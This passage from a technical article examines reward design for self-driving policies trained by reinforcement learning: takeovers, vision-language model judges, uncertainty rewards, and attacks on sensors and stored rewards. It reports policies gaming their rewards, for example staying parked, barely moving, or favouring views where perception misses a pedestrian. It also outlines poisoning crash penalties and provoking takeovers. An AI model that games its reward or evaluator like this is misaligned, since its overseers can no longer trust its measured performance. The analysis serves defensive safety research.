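Even a well-timed takeover can lead training to focus on the wrong decision. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 200 of them in CARLA. Half of the rebuilt cases involved a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road, and the rest involved a vehicle overtaking the car and cutting in sharply. Training from the moment of the takeover hardly improved the policy, because its mistake had usually come earlier.

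To find a better starting point, their program uses the traffic from the policy's earlier training to predict where each road user will go. It looks for the first moment at which someone did something that this model considers extremely unlikely, with a probability below 0.01%. The policy then practises from there, against other road users that sometimes repeat the recorded behaviour and sometimes react to the car. The team trained on under 5% of the cases and tested on similar ones:

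| Training | Collisions, crossing | Passed, crossing | Collisions, cut-in | Passed, cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recordings | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random starting point | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Identified starting point | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

With a random starting point, the policy often became too cautious and got stuck, which happened in 39% of the crossing tests.

Drivers also take over for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. Zhou and colleagues' program classes a takeover as casual if no road user did anything unusual. They tested it on 2,400 frames of normal driving, used in place of real casual takeovers, and it labelled 92.5% of them casual. The program would also wrongly class a takeover as casual if the policy drove badly while everyone else behaved normally.

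A penalty for takeovers can teach the policy to avoid driving altogether. In a simulator experiment in *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a car that received a constant penalty for each takeover learned to stay parked, which avoided takeovers. This was a single training run, but a crash penalty without a reward for progress creates the same incentive. A subtler risk is that the policy learns to make mistakes that drivers tend to overlook, because these aren't penalized.

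Takeovers require a lot of human work early in training and become scarce later. In Li and colleagues' simulated training, the person drove for 14,800 of the 50,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues cite an American average of 47,000 km per takeover. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars each covering 300 km a day would produce about two takeovers every three days. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) extracts more training from each takeover by reconstructing the scene in a simulator and letting the policy practise there. This also avoids much of the measurement problem, because the program can compute the reward from the reconstruction, though any object the car's sensors missed is likely to be missing there too.

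### Vision-language models that judge camera images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can judge qualities of a scene that are hard to write as a formula. For example, a car should brake for a pedestrian who is about to step off the pavement, but not for one who is equally close and staying on it. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to compute a reward during training and removes them before deployment, because they are too slow to drive a car.

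The reward has two parts. For the first, a network called CLIP measures how well an overhead image of the scene matches two fixed sentences:

R_static = 0.5 × sim(image, "The road is clear with no car accidents") − 0.5 × sim(image, "Two cars have collided with each other on the road")

Here sim is a similarity score between −1 and 1. The second part applies only when a fast object detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcycle or an animal in the front camera image. A larger model, Qwen3-VL, then generates a description of the danger from the last few frames, for example a cyclist crossing ahead. CLIP compares the camera image with this description instead of the sentence about a collision.

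The program adds the two parts, rescales the sum to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the maximum speed to get a desired speed. The reward is higher the closer the car's speed is to the desired speed, and the program multiplies this reward by factors for lane position, heading and stability. A collision brings a large separate penalty.

Qwen3-VL can label only about one moment per second, so the car doesn't wait for it. The program stores each step with a blank reward, a second process fills in the reward, and training mainly uses the completed steps.

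Huang and colleagues trained the policy in one CARLA town and tested it there on ten new routes, as well as in four other towns. They compared it with their earlier system, VLM-RL, which uses only the fixed sentences, and with ChatScene-PPO, which has a hand-written reward:

| Reward | Success, training town | Collisions per drive | Speed at collision | Success, other towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
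| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h | 5.8% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h | 6.8% |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 km/h | 14.3% |

The policy collided at much lower speeds, including in the new towns. However, it did not have the fewest collisions, and it almost never reached its destination in a town it hadn't trained in. Its success rate in the training town also varied by 15 percentage points between runs.

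In another test, the team removed the penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and let the drive continue after such a collision. The policy had 476 of these collisions during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene-PPO. The model's judgements may have prevented some collisions, but the policy's figure had a standard deviation of 176 between runs, which is larger than either difference. Collisions also remained too common for the judgements to replace the penalty.

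The success rate fell from 57% to 30% when Qwen3-VL labelled every frame instead of only those in which the detector found a pedestrian or similar hazard. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to false warnings, such as "A vehicle might suddenly appear" on a clear road, and to labels that arrived too late because of the extra processing. A smaller version of the detector missed a distant pedestrian and mistook a fire hydrant for a person. When the detector misses a hazard, Qwen3-VL never examines the scene.

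When the team used only the models' scores, without the factors for speed and lane position, the success rate was 40%. They attribute this to a policy that kept the road clear by hardly moving, but that doesn't fit well with the car's average speed of 14.0 km/h, compared with 14.5 km/h for the full system. The team trained each of these variants only once. Better evidence that cars can learn to hardly move comes from three rewards the team borrowed from robotics that also score images by their similarity to a description. Cars trained with them averaged less than 0.2 km/h in the tests and never reached a destination.

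Much of this reward was also free of sensor error, because the overhead images and collisions came from the simulator's exact record of the scene. The team also computed the reward for one recording from a real car passing an obstacle. The reward fell and recovered at the right times, but they did not train a policy with it.

### Rewarding the policy's own confidence

Uddin adds a reward for low uncertainty to the terms that guide the car before a crash. The weights are 0.4 for safety, 0.3 for progress, 0.15 for comfort and 0.15 for low uncertainty. The uncertainty estimate combines the noise in the observations with the disagreement between several critics. The added reward is meant to steer the policy toward states that the car can observe well, so a car behind a truck might drop back to get a better view.

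The software can be confident and wrong, however. Suppose it partly detects a pedestrian between two parked vans and reports a confidence of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. From a slightly different position, it misses the pedestrian completely and reports an empty road with a confidence of 0.95. The second position earns about 0.05 more per step, so the reward favours the position from which the software misses the pedestrian. Disagreement between critics has a similar weakness, since critics trained on the same faulty data can make the same mistake.

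The experiments took place in CARLA, partly in fog and heavy rain at night. The full system had 0.006 collisions per kilometre. When the reward covered only events such as collisions, the rate rose to 0.009, but this change removed all the guiding terms at once. No test removed the confidence term alone, so its effect is unknown.

Uddin also reduces random exploration when uncertainty is high. Without this mechanism, the collision rate was 0.008 per kilometre. Limiting exploration this way seems safer than rewarding the policy for reducing uncertainty, because the policy then gets no reward for appearing confident.

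### Attacks on sensors and reward data

An attacker can cause the same errors on purpose. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on a road and made a Tesla's driver-assistance system steer towards the oncoming lane. Other security researchers have used lasers to make a lidar miss real obstacles. The cars in these attacks were not learning as they drove. But if a car trained on the resulting data, the same false lane position could enter both its observation and its reward, and the mistake it learned would remain after the stickers were removed.

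Changing the stored rewards would be harder to notice, because the car would drive normally until the next round of training. The attacker would also need to change very few of them, because crashes are rare. If a policy crashes once in 50,000 trips, erasing the penalties for those crashes changes only 0.002% of the trips but removes all evidence that crashing is bad. An attacker might not need access to the data. People who repeatedly stepped in front of a fleet's cars at one junction could provoke takeovers and teach the policy to avoid that junction.

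Public evidence of attacks on a driving policy's reward seems to be lacking, so the size of this risk is hard to judge. Developers who train on fleet data can at least keep signed copies of the original recordings and recompute the rewards from them. This reveals whether the rewards were altered, but not whether a sensor recorded a false scene.

### Checking the reward from outside

The simplest countermeasure is to use several kinds of sensor. Waymo combines lidar, which measures shape, with cameras, which can read signs and traffic lights, and radar, which tracks speed through rain, fog and dust. If a camera and a radar each miss 5% of cyclists independently, both miss only 0.25%. But if a parked truck hides 2% of cyclists from both, both will miss at least 2%, however good the sensors on that car are.

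A program that computes the reward after the drive can also use what happened later. Suppose a car changes lanes while a truck hides a motorcycle, and the motorcycle comes into view 1.5 seconds afterwards. The program can trace the motorcycle's path backwards, work out that the car cut in 4 m ahead of it and add a penalty to the lane change. Only the reward uses the later data, and the policy still learns from what it could observe at the time. DriveVLM-RL fills in its rewards late but doesn't use later images. Later data doesn't help if the motorcycle never comes into view, and it can't establish what would have happened without a takeover.

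Another approach is to reject suspicious data before the policy learns from them. When a recorded reward differs from the program's prediction, Opryshko and colleagues' method trains two copies of the learner, one with the new data and one without. It scores both with the reward estimate learned so far and discards the data if they lower the score. In all seven of their simulated tasks, this prevented the learner from exploiting the false rewards, and the learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method needs an initial set of data without exploited rewards. If a car's camera has missed motorcycles from the beginning, the reward estimate contains the same error, so the bad data look normal.

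Waymo evaluates driving with a separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, which is unrelated to the critic in actor-critic methods. Waymo writes that without a good critic, the driving system risks judging its own performance. The Waymo Critic looks for bad driving in the millions of miles that the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks for safety, compliance with traffic law and comfort, so Waymo's engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

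Waymo doesn't give enough detail to show how independent the Critic is. If the Critic relies on the same perception output as the driver, it will miss the same motorcycle. Waymo publishes no figures for how much bad driving the Critic misses, and doesn't say whether the Critic's judgements serve directly as a training reward. If they do, the policy can learn to exploit the Critic's mistakes, as it can with flaws in any other reward.

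A developer can measure an evaluator's mistakes by having people review a random sample of drives, ideally with footage from outside the car. This would reveal the 40% detection rate on route B, but to estimate that rate with a standard error of five percentage points, the reviewers need about 96 violations, which means watching 4,800 km of driving. For a kind of violation that happens once per 10,000 km, they would have to watch almost a million km.
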